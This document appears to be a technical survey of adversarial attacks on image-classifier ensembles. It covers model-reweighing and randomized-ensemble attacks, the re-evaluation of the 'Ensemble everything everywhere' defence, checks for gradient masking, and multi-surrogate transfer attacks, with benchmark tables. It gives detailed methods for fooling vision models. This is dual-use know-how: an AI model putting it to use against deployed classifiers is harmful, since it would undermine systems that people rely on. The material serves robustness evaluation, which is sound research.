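When an ensemble averages probabilities, the attack can keep working on a member it has already fooled instead of the members that are still right. Suppose there are two classes, and the true class's logit leads by 10, 10 and 1 in three members. Each member's influence on the gradient is proportional to $p_m(1-p_m)$, where $p_m$ is its probability for the true class. That is 0.00005 for the two confident members and 0.197 for the third, so the attack mostly follows the third member's gradient and soon makes that member wrong. Even when the true class trails by 8 in the third member, that member still has about seven times as much influence as either of the others. The ensemble is still right at that point, with an average probability of 0.67 for the true class.

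A majority vote has no gradient, so Yu and colleagues replace it with a sharpened softmax, which saturates easily. They divide the logits by 0.1, which turns a lead of 2 for the true class into a lead of 20, and 32-bit arithmetic then rounds that class's probability to exactly 1.

Members' gradients can also cancel. Suppose that raising one pixel lowers the true class's lead in members A and B at a rate of 1 each and raises it in member C at a rate of 2. These effects sum to zero, so an attack on the summed logits doesn't change the pixel. This is right if the ensemble averages logits, because changing the pixel wouldn't affect the average lead. But if the ensemble votes, the attack misses a successful change, since raising the pixel enough would fool A and B, which would outvote C.

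Several defences train their members to disagree in this way. ADP makes the members differ in how they score the classes below their top choice. GAL directly reduces the similarity between their gradients, and TRS does this and also smooths the loss. DVERGE trains each member on adversarial examples crafted on another. All four are designed to stop adversarial examples from transferring between members, and their original papers reported robustness with averaged probabilities. Low transfer helps against an attacker who knows only one member, but a white-box attacker has the gradients of all of them.

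Choosing a member at random makes the gradient noisy, because an attacker who computes one gradient per step may get a different member's gradient each time. Averaging over the members removes this noise, but the attack can still fail for another reason, explained below.

### How MORA sets the weights

Yu and colleagues designed MORA, short for model-reweighing attack, for ensembles that combine their members' outputs. It gives each member a weight that depends on how much that member can change the ensemble's answer. Write $k_m$ for the true class's lead in member $m$ and $k_E$ for its lead in the combined output. The attack succeeds when $k_E$ falls below zero, so the natural weight is

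$$\lambda_m = \frac{\partial k_E}{\partial k_m}$$

With averaged probabilities, member $m$ contributes $(s_y - s_w)/M$ to $k_E$, where $s$ is the softmax of its logits and $w$ is its strongest wrong class. If the attack raises the logit of $w$ slightly, $k_m$ falls by the same amount, and $s_y - s_w$ falls at the rate $s_w(1 + s_y - s_w)$. Yu and colleagues also divide the logits by a temperature $\tau$ before the softmax, which gives

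$$\lambda_m = \mathbb{1}\{k_m > 0\}\;\frac{s_w\,(1 + s_y - s_w)}{\tau M}, \qquad s = \mathrm{softmax}(z_m/\tau)$$

The indicator sets the weight to zero once the member is wrong. The same formula applies to votes, which the attack treats as a sharpened softmax. For averaged logits, every member has the same effect on the ensemble's lead, so the weight is $\mathbb{1}\{k_m > 0\}$.

MORA's formula gives the most weight to members that are still right but close to being wrong. Min-max does nearly the opposite, giving the most weight to the member that is hardest to fool, because it has to fool every member. With two classes and $\tau = 1$, MORA gives a member with a lead of 1 about 4,300 times as much weight as one with a lead of 10. At $\tau = 5$, it gives only 2.4 times as much. Yu and colleagues used $\tau = 5$ for averaged probabilities and $\tau = 10$ for votes in their main tests, because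 higher values can speed up the attack.

The attack then maximises cross-entropy on a mixture of two sets of logits:

$$L\Big(\beta\;\mathrm{norm}\big(\textstyle\sum_m \lambda_m z_m\big) + (1-\beta)\;\mathrm{norm}(z_E),\; y\Big)$$

Here $z_E$ is the ensemble's combined output. When the true class leads, "norm" divides its input by the size of that lead, which it treats as a constant when taking the gradient, much as MIFPE does. The lead is then always 1, so cross-entropy can't saturate. When the true class doesn't lead, "norm" returns zero. At $\beta = 0$ the attack uses only the combined output, and at $\beta = 1$ it uses only the members' logits, which haven't passed through the ensemble's softmax or vote.

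One run proceeds as follows:

1. The attack starts from a random point within the budget.
2. It computes every member's logits and the combined output, and stops if the ensemble is wrong.
3. It computes the weights, holds them fixed, and takes the sign of the loss's gradient.
4. It takes a step and projects the picture back into the budget. The step size in iteration $i$ of $I$ is $\epsilon(1+\cos(i\pi/I))$, which shrinks from $2\epsilon$ almost to zero. A momentum term mixes in a quarter of the previous move, as in Auto-PGD.

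The standard version runs 100 iterations for each of five values of $\beta$ from 0 to 1 instead of using random restarts. A longer version also targets each of the nine wrong classes for 100 iterations. Each iteration takes one gradient evaluation per member, so the standard version needs up to 4,000 evaluations for an ensemble of eight.

### What MORA found in 2022

These are the robust accuracies of eight-member ensembles with averaged probabilities on CIFAR-10, again with a budget of 0.01. The column headings give the maximum number of iterations:

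| Defence | Clean accuracy | PGD with momentum (500) | AutoAttack (4,900) | MORA (500) | MORA with targets (1,400) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 93.48% | 9.22% | 3.94% | 1.70% | 1.32% |
| GAL | 92.45% | 53.39% | 37.46% | 28.71% | 27.44% |
| DVERGE | 91.65% | 59.13% | 56.71% | 55.68% | 55.57% |
| TRS | 73.01% | 18.02% | 16.51% | 15.90% | 15.64% |

PGD overrated GAL's robustness by about 25 points, and AutoAttack still overrated it by 9 despite using almost ten times as many iterations as MORA. The differences were much smaller for DVERGE and TRS, though AutoAttack did worse on smaller DVERGE ensembles. With five members, AutoAttack left DVERGE with 43.29% accuracy, compared with 40.02% for MORA.

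Which attack is stronger depends on how the ensemble combines its models' outputs. With voting, MORA reduced the GAL ensemble's accuracy to 21.66%, and AutoAttack reduced it to 31.39%. With averaged logits, AutoAttack was slightly stronger, leaving 30.89% accuracy to MORA's 31.52%. This suggests that AutoAttack is weak against the softmax and the vote rather than against ensembles in general.

Yu and colleagues also added MORA's components to PGD one at a time. These are the results for the eight-member GAL ensemble:

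| Attack, with each change added to the previous ones | Averaged probabilities | Votes | Averaged logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with a fixed step of $\epsilon/4$ | 54.60% | 51.37% | 54.64% |
| Momentum | 53.39% | 49.56% | 53.67% |
| Stop at the first success | 50.53% | 44.92% | 50.68% |
| Shrinking step size | 37.17% | 29.36% | 31.37% |
| Members' own logits | 30.51% | 27.90% | 31.25% |
| Normalised logits | 29.71% | 29.27% | 31.28% |
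| Adjusted weights | 28.50% | 21.62% | 31.57% |
| Nine targets | 27.44% | 20.16% | 30.66% |

On this ensemble, the adjusted weights that MORA is named for lowered robust accuracy by only 1.2 points with averaged probabilities, but by 7.7 points with votes. The largest drop under every rule came from the shrinking step size, which is not specific to ensembles. With averaged probabilities, that change brought PGD almost exactly to AutoAttack's result, and using the members' own logits then gave most of the rest of MORA's lead. The order in which the components were added may affect how much each seems to contribute, but much of PGD's failure here was clearly due to a poor step size.

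Stopping PGD at the first success also makes a difference of three to five points here, because PGD can otherwise move away from an adversarial example it has found.

Under MORA, ensembles were usually most robust when they averaged their members' logits. The eight-member DVERGE ensemble kept 60.49% accuracy with averaged logits, 55.57% with averaged probabilities and only 46.10% with voting, even though an attacker must fool at least half the members to defeat the vote. This may be because a member that is barely wrong casts a full vote against the true class but hardly changes the averaged logits.

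None of these ensembles is robust at the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.03, where the longest version of MORA reduced the accuracy of each to below 5%. DVERGE with eight members and averaged probabilities had 2.34% accuracy under MORA, compared with 6.84% under AutoAttack.

### When the attacks agree

Adversarial training largely removed the problem. Yu and colleagues attacked DVERGE ensembles with adversarially trained members at a budget of 0.03 and found these robust accuracies with averaged probabilities:

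| Members | Clean accuracy | PGD with momentum | AutoAttack | MORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 83.78% | 44.85% | 42.70% | 42.91% |
| 5 | 86.09% | 42.40% | 40.85% | 41.05% |
| 8 | 86.69% | 40.58% | 39.40% | 39.49% |

PGD was at most about two points behind the other attacks, and AutoAttack was slightly stronger than MORA. The attacks agreed just as well with averaged logits. When the members voted, however, the three-member ensemble kept 55.35% accuracy under PGD but only 38.59% under MORA. PGD can therefore be unreliable even against adversarially trained members if the ensemble's rule for combining their outputs hides the gradient.

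Larger ensembles were less robust under all three attacks. Going from three members to eight lowered robust accuracy by more than three points and raised clean accuracy by about three. The experiment doesn't show why. The cause may be the familiar trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, or DVERGE may train each member less well when there are more of them.

### Why an exact expectation is not enough

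The standard attack on defences that choose a member at random was adaptive PGD, which runs PGD on the expected loss $\sum_i \alpha_i L(f_i(x+\delta), y)$. With only a few members, the attacker can compute this sum exactly, so the gradient has no noise, but Dbouk and Shanbhag showed in 2022 that the attack can still fail.

Suppose a defence picks member A or member B with equal probability. The true class leads by 0.8 in both, and changing two pixels by $(\delta_1, \delta_2)$ lowers that lead by $10\delta_1$ in A and by $10\delta_2$ in B. With an l2 budget of 0.1, the change (0.1, 0) fools A and cuts the expected accuracy to one half. Adaptive PGD starts with equal gradients for both pixels and moves to (0.071, 0.071), where the true class still leads by 0.093 in each member, so the expected accuracy stays at 1.

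More steps wouldn't help, because that point has the highest expected cross-entropy within the budget, at 0.648 compared with 0.585 at (0.1, 0). The attack maximized expected loss when it should have minimized expected accuracy. Expected accuracy falls only when some member changes its answer, whereas expected loss also rises when several members become less confident without changing theirs.

For linear members with two classes, Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that every step of adaptive PGD is the same as a PGD step against a single made-up classifier whose weights blend the members' weights. An input that fools this classifier may fool none of the members. If the members' weights cancel, the blend has no gradient and the attack stops changing the input. A defence that trains its members to have dissimilar gradients can therefore look robust for this reason alone.

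### The ARC attack

Their alternative, Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers (ARC), works on one member at a time and keeps track of expected accuracy instead of expected loss. For linear members it has four steps:

1. It orders the members by their probability of being drawn and starts with $\delta = 0$.
2. For the next member, it finds the shortest distance $\zeta$ from the clean picture to the decision boundary, and the direction $u$ of unit length that leads there.
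3. It adds $\beta u$ to the current change and rescales the result to length $\epsilon$. If $\zeta < \epsilon$, it chooses $\beta$ large enough that the new change is certain to fool this member.
4. It keeps the new change unless expected accuracy has gone up, then moves on to the next member.

The value of $\beta$ in the third step is

$$\beta = \frac{\epsilon\, r}{\epsilon - \zeta} + \rho$$

where $r$ is the distance from the current picture to the member's boundary and $\rho$ is a small constant, $0.05\epsilon$ in their experiments.

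In the example, ARC starts with A and finds (0.1, 0). For B, both $r$ and $\zeta$ are 0.08, so $\beta$ is 0.405 and the candidate is about (0.024, 0.097). That fools B but no longer fools A. Expected accuracy is one half with either perturbation, the lowest possible here because fooling both members would need a budget of more than 0.113.

Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that if all members are linear and classify the clean picture correctly, ARC finds a change that fools at least one member whenever such a change exists, though it may not find the change that fools the most members. This guarantee doesn't hold for neural networks, because ARC only approximates each member as linear near the current picture, takes a small step, and repeats.

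Each step of ARC also takes more computation than a step of adaptive PGD, because ARC needs the gradients of several classes to find the nearest boundary. On CIFAR-100, considering only four of the wrong classes made the attack more than 14 times as fast without weakening it.

The main target was boosted adversarial training (BAT), a defence from 2020. It first trains one network adversarially, then trains a second on adversarial examples crafted on the first. The defence draws the first about 90% of the time. These are the robust accuracies under an l-infinity budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, or 4 for ImageNet:

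| Test set | First network alone, PGD | Random pair, adaptive PGD | Random pair, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 45.66% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.29% | 33.37% | 17.45% |
| SVHN | 53.55% | 65.99% | 52.01% |
| ImageNet | 24.33% | 35.92% | 19.54% |

Adaptive PGD made the pair look 11 to 15 points more robust than the first network alone, but under ARC the pair was less robust on every test set. The first column comes from a different attack, so the comparison doesn't quite prove that the second network does harm. Dbouk and Shanbhag tested this by varying the odds of using each network and running ARC each time, and the defence was always most robust when it used only the first network.

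Adaptive PGD became slightly weaker when given more computation. On the CIFAR-10 pair, accuracy under attack was 61.10% without a random start, 62.80% with one, and 62.95% with ten restarts. Restarts can only increase the expected loss the attack finds, so this result fits the explanation that the attack maximises the wrong quantity.

ARC also worked well against an ensemble that picks one of three DVERGE networks at random. Each network stayed about 87% accurate on adversarial images crafted on the others but had no robustness to images crafted on itself. At a budget of 8, the ensemble's accuracy was 43.36% under adaptive PGD, about the same as a single adversarially trained network's, but 14.88% under ARC.

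### When random choice does help

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out when a random choice between two models can be better than always using the more robust one. Let $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ be the shares of pictures on which the strongest possible attack fools each model. Let $P$ be the share on which the attacker can fool either model but no single change fools both. Random choice helps exactly when

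$$P > |\eta_1 - \eta_2|$$

It is then best to choose each model with probability 1/2, and the attack succeeds at an average rate of $\tfrac{1}{2}(\eta_1 + \eta_2 - P)$. For example, if the attacker can fool each model on half the pictures and $P$ is 20%, choosing at random lowers the success rate from 50% to 40%.

BAT is unlikely to meet this condition. Its second network has no robustness, so $\eta_2 = 1$. If PGD's figure for the CIFAR-10 network above is correct, $\eta_1$ is about 0.543 and $P$ would have to exceed 0.457. For more than 84% of the images where the first network is vulnerable, there would then have to be no single perturbation that fools both networks. This is implausible given how often adversarial examples transfer. The theorem also contradicts the claim by BAT's developers that 90-to-10 odds are uniquely optimal.

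For $M$ models with $\eta_1 \le \dots \le \eta_M$, the success rate is at most $\eta_M$ and at least the smallest of the values $\eta_k/k$. Choosing a model at random is therefore never less robust than using the worst member alone. Averaging logits does not guarantee this. The lower limit also restricts how much random choice can help weak members. If the attacker can always fool each of three models separately, the ensemble's robust accuracy is at most two thirds.

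Guided by this, Dbouk and Shanbhag developed BARRE, which trains each new member on adversarial examples for the whole ensemble, including the member in training. Under ARC, five small ResNets trained this way had a robust accuracy of 47.35% on CIFAR-10, compared with 41.99% for one adversarially trained network. An ensemble of five independently trained robust networks reached 45.77%, so most of the gain came from having several robust members.

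With four members, BARRE matched the robustness of MRBoost, which averages the outputs of all its members, using a quarter of the computation per answer (46.44% against 46.34%). This is good evidence that choosing a member at random can help when the members are already robust. But the robustness figures all come from the ARC attack, and a stronger attack could lower them.

### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

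A defence can also build an ensemble inside a single network. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, gave a ResNet-152 four copies of each picture at once, at widths of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels. They added random noise to each copy, shifted it by up to three pixels and slightly altered its contrast and colour. They also attached classifiers to intermediate layers, because an attack that changes the final layer's prediction from dog to car may leave the predictions from earlier layers unchanged.

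A rule called CrossMax combines these layers' predictions and is meant to stop one confident outlier from deciding the answer. It first subtracts each predictor's highest logit from all of that predictor's logits. It then subtracts each class's highest remaining value from all of that class's values, and takes the median or the $k$-th highest value for each class.

Suppose three predictors give cat, dog and fox the logits (5, 3, 0), (4, 3, 1) and (0, 9, 1). The averages are 3, 5 and 0.67, so with averaging, the third predictor alone would change the answer from "cat" to "dog". Subtracting each predictor's highest logit instead gives (0, −2, −5), (0, −1, −3) and (−9, 0, −8). The highest values for the three classes are now 0, 0 and −3, and subtracting them leaves medians of 0 for cat, −1 for dog and −2 for fox, so the answer is "cat".

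The final score for each class depends directly on only one predictor at a time, and the choice of predictor changes as the attack proceeds. Fort and Lakshminarayanan present this as an advantage, since the attacker has to keep adjusting to the change. But it also makes the gradient change abruptly, so a gradient attack may fail even if adversarial examples are easy to reach by another route.

Without adversarial training, they reported a robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack with a budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. Light adversarial training raised these figures to 78% and 51%. They also found that attacks on the network produced recognisable features of the target class, which they took as a sign of robustness.

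Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its released code and then strengthened the attack step by step. They tested 100 pictures from each dataset and averaged ten runs:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
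| PGD on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with further tuning | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of the tuned PGD and Auto-PGD attacks | 10.9% | 13.6% |

For the fourth row, they replaced CrossMax with a plain average, attacked that copy, and tested the pictures on the real defence. This was the largest single improvement to the attack on CIFAR-10. The pictures fooled the defence even though they were crafted without CrossMax, which suggests that CrossMax was not the source of real robustness.

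Researchers call the averaging in the fifth row, which MIME also uses, expectation over transformation. The further tuning used up to 400 steps, up to 100 gradients per step, and a margin loss instead of cross-entropy. That allows up to 40,000 gradient evaluations per picture, so part of the gap between this attack and AutoAttack comes from the extra computation. In a small test with Auto-PGD, using more than 100 gradients per step did not consistently help.

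The starting figure of 61.8% for CIFAR-10 is lower than the published 72% because Fort and Lakshminarayanan hadn't released their larger models. Zhang and colleagues also didn't test the adversarially trained versions, which may have kept more real robustness. The final percentages are rough because they come from only 100 images, but a drop of about 50 points on CIFAR-10 is far too large to be chance.

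Every part of this attack was already known. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) had also used attacks adapted to the defence to show that ensembles built on input transformations were less robust than expected. In 2021, Yao, Bielik and colleagues automated the search through the usual methods in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*. Their tool tries removing layers, replacing the gradients of problematic ones, changing the loss and averaging over randomness. On 10 of 24 defences it produced between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and on the other 14 it was about as strong and typically twice as fast.

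### Checks that reveal a failing attack

A plot of the loss can show masking before anyone has found a better attack. Zhang and colleagues plotted the loss over a plane through an image, with one axis pointing towards a known adversarial example and the other at right angles to it. The surface was full of spikes. Most of the spikes disappeared when they fixed the random noise, and averaging over the noise also smoothed the surface on a large scale. They concluded that randomness was one of the things blocking the gradient.

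They also tested the attack itself, using a method designed by other researchers. The tester keeps the defended network but retrains its last layer so that every picture is guaranteed to have an adversarial example nearby. A sound attack should find nearly all of these. The attack from the original evaluation of "Ensemble everything everywhere" found only 60%, so its failure on the real defence was weak evidence of robustness.

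Another common check compares gradient attacks with one that uses no gradients, such as AutoAttack's Square Attack. If the gradient-free attack does better, something is wrong with the gradient. But Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) found in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* that random choice can defeat this check too. They placed a small denoising network in front of a fixed classifier and trained the network very slowly for one pass through the data or less. The combined model's layers were all ordinary and usable, yet it resisted gradient attacks, including those in AutoAttack.

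Square Attack could partly break a single network of this kind, but not an ensemble that picks one of three at random. One such ensemble for CIFAR-10, built on adversarially trained classifiers, kept 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack and 18.2% under an attack adapted to the ensemble. AutoAttack has a separate version for randomised defences, but it contains only gradient attacks, so it can't reveal this kind of masking. AutoAttack warns users who run the wrong version, but Boytsov and colleagues point out that the warning is easy to miss.

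Recognisable features in adversarial pictures are not a reliable sign of robustness. Attacks on robust networks often produce them, but so did attacks on "Ensemble everything everywhere" and an earlier defence, ME-Net, and both defences turned out to have little robustness.

Evaluators should also check that the attack stays within its budget. The first version of the re-evaluation by Zhang and colleagues overstated its results because each stage of the attack measured its budget from the end of the previous stage instead of from the clean picture, so the changes could be ten times the permitted size. Fort found the error, and the figures above come from the corrected version. For the corrected PGD attack, the researchers saved the adversarial pictures to disk, then used a separate program to compare them with the original pictures and test them on the unmodified defence.

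## Does crafting on several surrogate models beat crafting on one?

In a surrogate attack, a picture crafted on several known models usually fools the target more often than one crafted on a single model. The reason is harder to identify because the usual experiment changes several things at once. An attack on four surrogates computes four times as many gradients per step as an attack on one, and a set of four is also more likely to include a model that resembles the target.

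### The original argument

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, argued that a picture that fools several models is more likely to fool another. To make a target label $t$ transfer, they minimised

$$-\ln \sum_m \alpha_m\, p_{m,t}(x+\delta)$$

where $p_{m,t}$ is the probability that surrogate $m$ gives to the target label and the weights $\alpha_m$ are equal. They took five ImageNet networks, held out each in turn as the target, and crafted 100 pictures on the other four. These are the success rates on the held-out network, next to those of the single surrogate that did best on it:

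| Target | Any wrong label, best single surrogate | Any wrong label, four surrogates | Chosen label, best single surrogate | Chosen label, four surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 81% | 100% | 4% | 38% |
| ResNet-101 | 87% | 99% | 2% | 43% |
| ResNet-50 | 83% | 98% | 3% | 46% |
| VGG-16 | 81% | 94% | 2% | 24% |
| GoogLeNet | 95% | 95% | 1% | 11% |

For untargeted attacks, crafting on four surrogates worked better than crafting on one for every target except GoogLeNet, where VGG-16 alone did just as well. The four-surrogate attack also changed the images less, with a root-mean-square change of about 17 on the 0-to-255 scale, compared with about 23 for the single-surrogate attacks.

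The targeted attack made larger changes with four surrogates (about 30) than with one (about 23), so the comparison favours the four. But the size of the change can't explain the whole gap, because larger changes did not help the targeted attacks on single models. Similarity between the surrogates and the target probably explains part of it. When the target was a ResNet, the surrogates included the other two ResNets, and the chosen label transferred 38% to 46% of the time. The rate was 24% for VGG-16 and 11% for GoogLeNet, which had no model from the same family among their surrogates.

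Liu and colleagues also submitted their targeted pictures to Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service. They judged the returned labels irrelevant for 76% of the pictures crafted on four surrogates and 57% of those crafted on VGG-16. They judged the labels close to the target label for 18% and 2%, respectively.

### Fusing logits, probabilities or losses

The 2016 attack averaged the surrogates' probabilities. A year later, *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* compared this with averaging their logits or their losses. The attack was MIM, with ten steps and a budget of 16, and each target was again the one network left out of a set, this time of four. The second column gives the best result for MIM on a single surrogate, from another experiment in the same paper:

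| Target | Best single surrogate | Averaged losses | Averaged probabilities | Averaged logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 69.8% | 81.9% | 83.3% | 87.9% |
| Inception v4 | 62.1% | 72.5% | 77.4% | 81.2% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 54.9% | 70.8% | 73.9% | 76.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 50.6% | 65.2% | 67.0% | 69.6% |

Averaging logits worked best throughout, and most later attacks have adopted it. The paper attributes this to logits preserving more detail about each model's output. Another likely reason is that averaged losses give most of the weight to surrogates that the picture already fools. But the choice of fusion made a difference of only 4 to 9 points, while going from one surrogate to three added 18 to 22.

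### Reducing the variance between surrogates

An average gradient can still suit the particular surrogates too closely. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability*, tried to prevent this with an attack called SVRE, which explores the area around the current picture before each real step. It computes the average gradient $\bar g$ at the current picture $x_t$, then takes a series of trial steps (16 for four surrogates). For each trial step, it draws one surrogate $k$ at random and uses

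$$\nabla_x L_k(\tilde x) - \nabla_x L_k(x_t) + \bar g$$

where $\tilde x$ is the trial picture. The second and third terms remove the amount by which this surrogate differed from the average at $x_t$. If its gradient at one pixel was 3 there, the average was 1, and its gradient is now 2.5, the attack uses 0.5. After the last trial step, SVRE goes back to $x_t$ and takes one real step along the momentum accumulated from the trial gradients.

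With MIM as the base attack and three surrogates, SVRE raised average success on the held-out network from 84.1% to 93.6%, but it used nine times as many gradient evaluations. Xiong and colleagues therefore ran MIM without SVRE for more steps, up to the same total of 360 evaluations, and it transferred less well than before.

So extra steps don't explain SVRE's gain, but there are better ways to use extra gradients. In the same experiments, a plain ensemble attack with five rescaled copies of the picture, random resizing and smoothed gradients reached 97.1%, which beat SVRE with MIM. This attack takes about five times as many gradients as plain MIM. Adding SVRE to it gained only 1.3 points.

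### AdaEA

AdaEA, short for adaptive ensemble attack, changes the surrogates' weights at every step. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *An Adaptive Model Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, designed it for sets that mix convolutional networks with transformers, whose gradients differ most. Each step of the attack has five parts:

1. It computes the gradient $g_i$ of every surrogate $i$ at the current picture.
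2. It makes one trial picture per surrogate, $x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)$, and measures the cross-entropy $s_{k,i}$ of every surrogate $k$ on it.
3. It scores each surrogate by how well its gradient works on the others, compared with how well their own gradients work:

$$\rho_i = \frac{\beta}{K-1}\sum_{k \ne i} \frac{s_{k,i}}{s_{k,k}}$$

4. It applies softmax to the $K$ scores to get the weights, averages the logits with those weights, and computes the gradient of the resulting loss.
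5. It sets this gradient to zero at pixels where the surrogates disagree too much, then takes a sign step and clips the result to the budget.

If the average ratios for three surrogates are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, then with the usual $\beta = 10$ the scores are 8, 7 and 6, and the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Unlike the min-max attack, AdaEA gives the most weight to the surrogate whose gradient is most useful against the other surrogates, even if one of those still classifies the picture correctly.

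To measure how much the surrogates disagree at a pixel, AdaEA treats each surrogate's gradients for the three colour values as a vector and averages the cosine of the angle between each pair of vectors. If the average is −0.3 or lower, AdaEA leaves the pixel unchanged in that step. With four surrogates the average can't go below −1/3, so AdaEA skips a pixel only if the four directions nearly cancel, as when two vectors point one way and two point the opposite way. If three point one way and one points the opposite way, the average is zero and AdaEA changes the pixel.

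Chen and colleagues used four small surrogates (ResNet-18, Inception v3 and two transformers) against eight larger models, half of them transformers. The budget was 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, with 20 steps and no momentum. These are the average success rates on the eight targets:

| Test set | Equal weights | SVRE | AdaEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 26.6% | 29.4% | 45.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 63.8% | 66.2% | 71.1% |
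| ImageNet | 46.4% | 46.4% | 49.4% |

The gain is large on CIFAR-10 but only three points on ImageNet. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, the weights alone added 12.5 points, the filter alone added 15.1, and the two together added 17.5, so they mostly fix the same problem.

The comparison with SVRE is less reliable. Chen and colleagues ran SVRE with four trial steps instead of 16. With MIM as the base attack, it did 14 points worse than equal weights, which contradicts the original SVRE results and suggests that these settings didn't suit it.

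### More models or more gradients?

The best control for computation comes from Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*. Their Selective Ensemble Attack (SEA) draws a new random set of surrogates from a larger pool at every step. The attacker can thus use more models in total without computing more gradients. These are the results with MIM, averaged over eight ImageNet targets, with ten steps and a budget of 16:

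| Surrogates available to the attack | Surrogates per step | Gradient evaluations per picture | Success on the targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 40 | 72.6% |
| 20 | 4 | 40 | 88.4% |
| 20 | 20 | 200 | 93.2% |

Drawing four models at each step from a pool of twenty, instead of using the same four throughout, raised the success rate by 15.8 points with no extra gradients. Using all twenty at every step took five times as many gradients and added another 4.8 points. A smaller experiment on four defended models had a similar result. Attacks crafted on three surrogates succeeded 30.8% of the time. Drawing three from a pool of four at each step raised this to 35.1%, and using all four at every step raised it only to 35.2%.

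Yang and colleagues also varied the number of surrogates per step from 1 to 20, and SEA's lead over a fixed set was widest when that number was small. With one surrogate per step, the fixed-set attack computes every gradient on the same model, while SEA uses the same amount of computation but computes each gradient on a newly drawn model. SEA's lead in this case is the most direct evidence that several surrogates beat one, although a single surrogate chosen because it resembles the target might narrow the gap.

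Resemblance between the surrogates and the targets can't explain all of the gain in the table. The twenty surrogates were all convolutional networks, yet SEA's success rate on a Vision Transformer was 77.3%, compared with 54.7% for the fixed set of four. On a Swin transformer, which computes attention within small windows of the image, it was 78.6% against 52.0%.

The same study tested the more elaborate attacks again, each with a fixed set of four surrogates and MIM:

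| Attack | Success on the targets | Minutes for 1,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| AdaEA | 73.8% | 88.7 |
| SVRE | 79.8% | 36.8 |
| SEA, four drawn from 20 | 88.4% | 5.9 |

AdaEA was only 1.2 points better than equal weights here, perhaps because its weights and filter have less to correct when every surrogate is a convolutional network. The table shows that an attacker with a pool of models and limited time gains more from using the whole pool than from refining the weights of four. Because SEA used more models, the table doesn't show that random selection is a better way to combine the same four.

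Returns diminish as the pool grows. In 2024 a different group, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, ran targeted attacks on 1 to 64 surrogates and found that success on a new model followed

$$\text{success rate} = a \ln T + c$$

where $T$ is the number of surrogates and $a$ and $c$ depend on the target. Each doubling therefore adds the same number of points, so going from 32 surrogates to 64 gains no more than going from one to two. They used every surrogate at every step, so the cost rose in proportion to $T$, and the formula combines the effect of more models with that of more gradients.

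They also warn that the averaged gradient shrinks almost to zero when MIM uses many normally trained surrogates, because the individual gradients conflict. In the 2025 tests, MIM still did better with twenty surrogates than with four, though those attacks were untargeted and had twice the budget. MIM also rescales each gradient and uses only signs, so a small average need not stop it unless the average's direction becomes meaningless.

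### Variety and resemblance

Variety among the surrogates also helps, but less than their number did in the tests above. Yang and colleagues compared four sets of four surrogates, each from a single convolutional family (ResNet, VGG, DenseNet or DPN), with a mixed set that had one model from each family. All five attacks computed the same number of gradients. Averaged over the six of eight targets that were not also surrogates, the mixed set's success rate was 71.9%, about seven points above the single-family average of 64.5%. It was two points above the best single-family set, DenseNet (69.9%), while the worst, VGG, reached 55.2%.

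A surrogate closely related to the target can matter far more than either. The AdaEA experiments on CIFAR-10 include several sets of surrogates attacked with equal weights, and BiT-101 and Swin-S were among the targets:

| Surrogates | Success on BiT-101 | Success on Swin-S |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Inception v3, ViT-T | 13.2% | 21.7% |
| ResNet-18, Inception v3, ViT-T, DeiT-T | 17.6% | 35.4% |
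| ResNet-18, Inception v3, BiT-50 | 68.2% | 21.0% |
| Inception v3, ViT-T, Swin-T | 9.3% | 71.4% |

Replacing ViT-T with BiT-50 in the first set raised success on BiT-101 by 55 points, and replacing ResNet-18 with Swin-T raised success on Swin-S by 50 points. Both swaps kept the number of models and gradients the same. Adding a fourth surrogate that was not a close relative raised success by 4 and 14 points.

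Adding a surrogate can make an attack less successful on some targets. With three transformers as surrogates, an attack that weighted them equally fooled the transformer targets 69.8% of the time on average. Adding ResNet-18 lowered this to 54.5%, although success on the convolutional targets rose from 36.7% to 43.8%. With AdaEA's adaptive weights, success on the transformer targets stayed just under 73% with or without ResNet-18. Adaptive weights seem most useful when the surrogates are of different kinds, and SAGA also needed very unequal weights for such a mix.

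How well an attack seems to transfer depends heavily on the choice of targets. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability*, Yu, Gu and colleagues (2023) tested 12 attacks on 18 ImageNet models: convolutional networks, transformers, spiking networks, and "dynamic" networks that examine a picture in several stages. They crafted each picture on one of seven source models, with a budget of 16. Pictures crafted with MIM on ResNet-50 fooled DenseNet-121 67.1% of the time but the large transformer ViT-L/16 only 2.8% of the time. Those crafted with MIM on a smaller transformer, ViT-B/16, fooled ViT-L/16 49.6% of the time.

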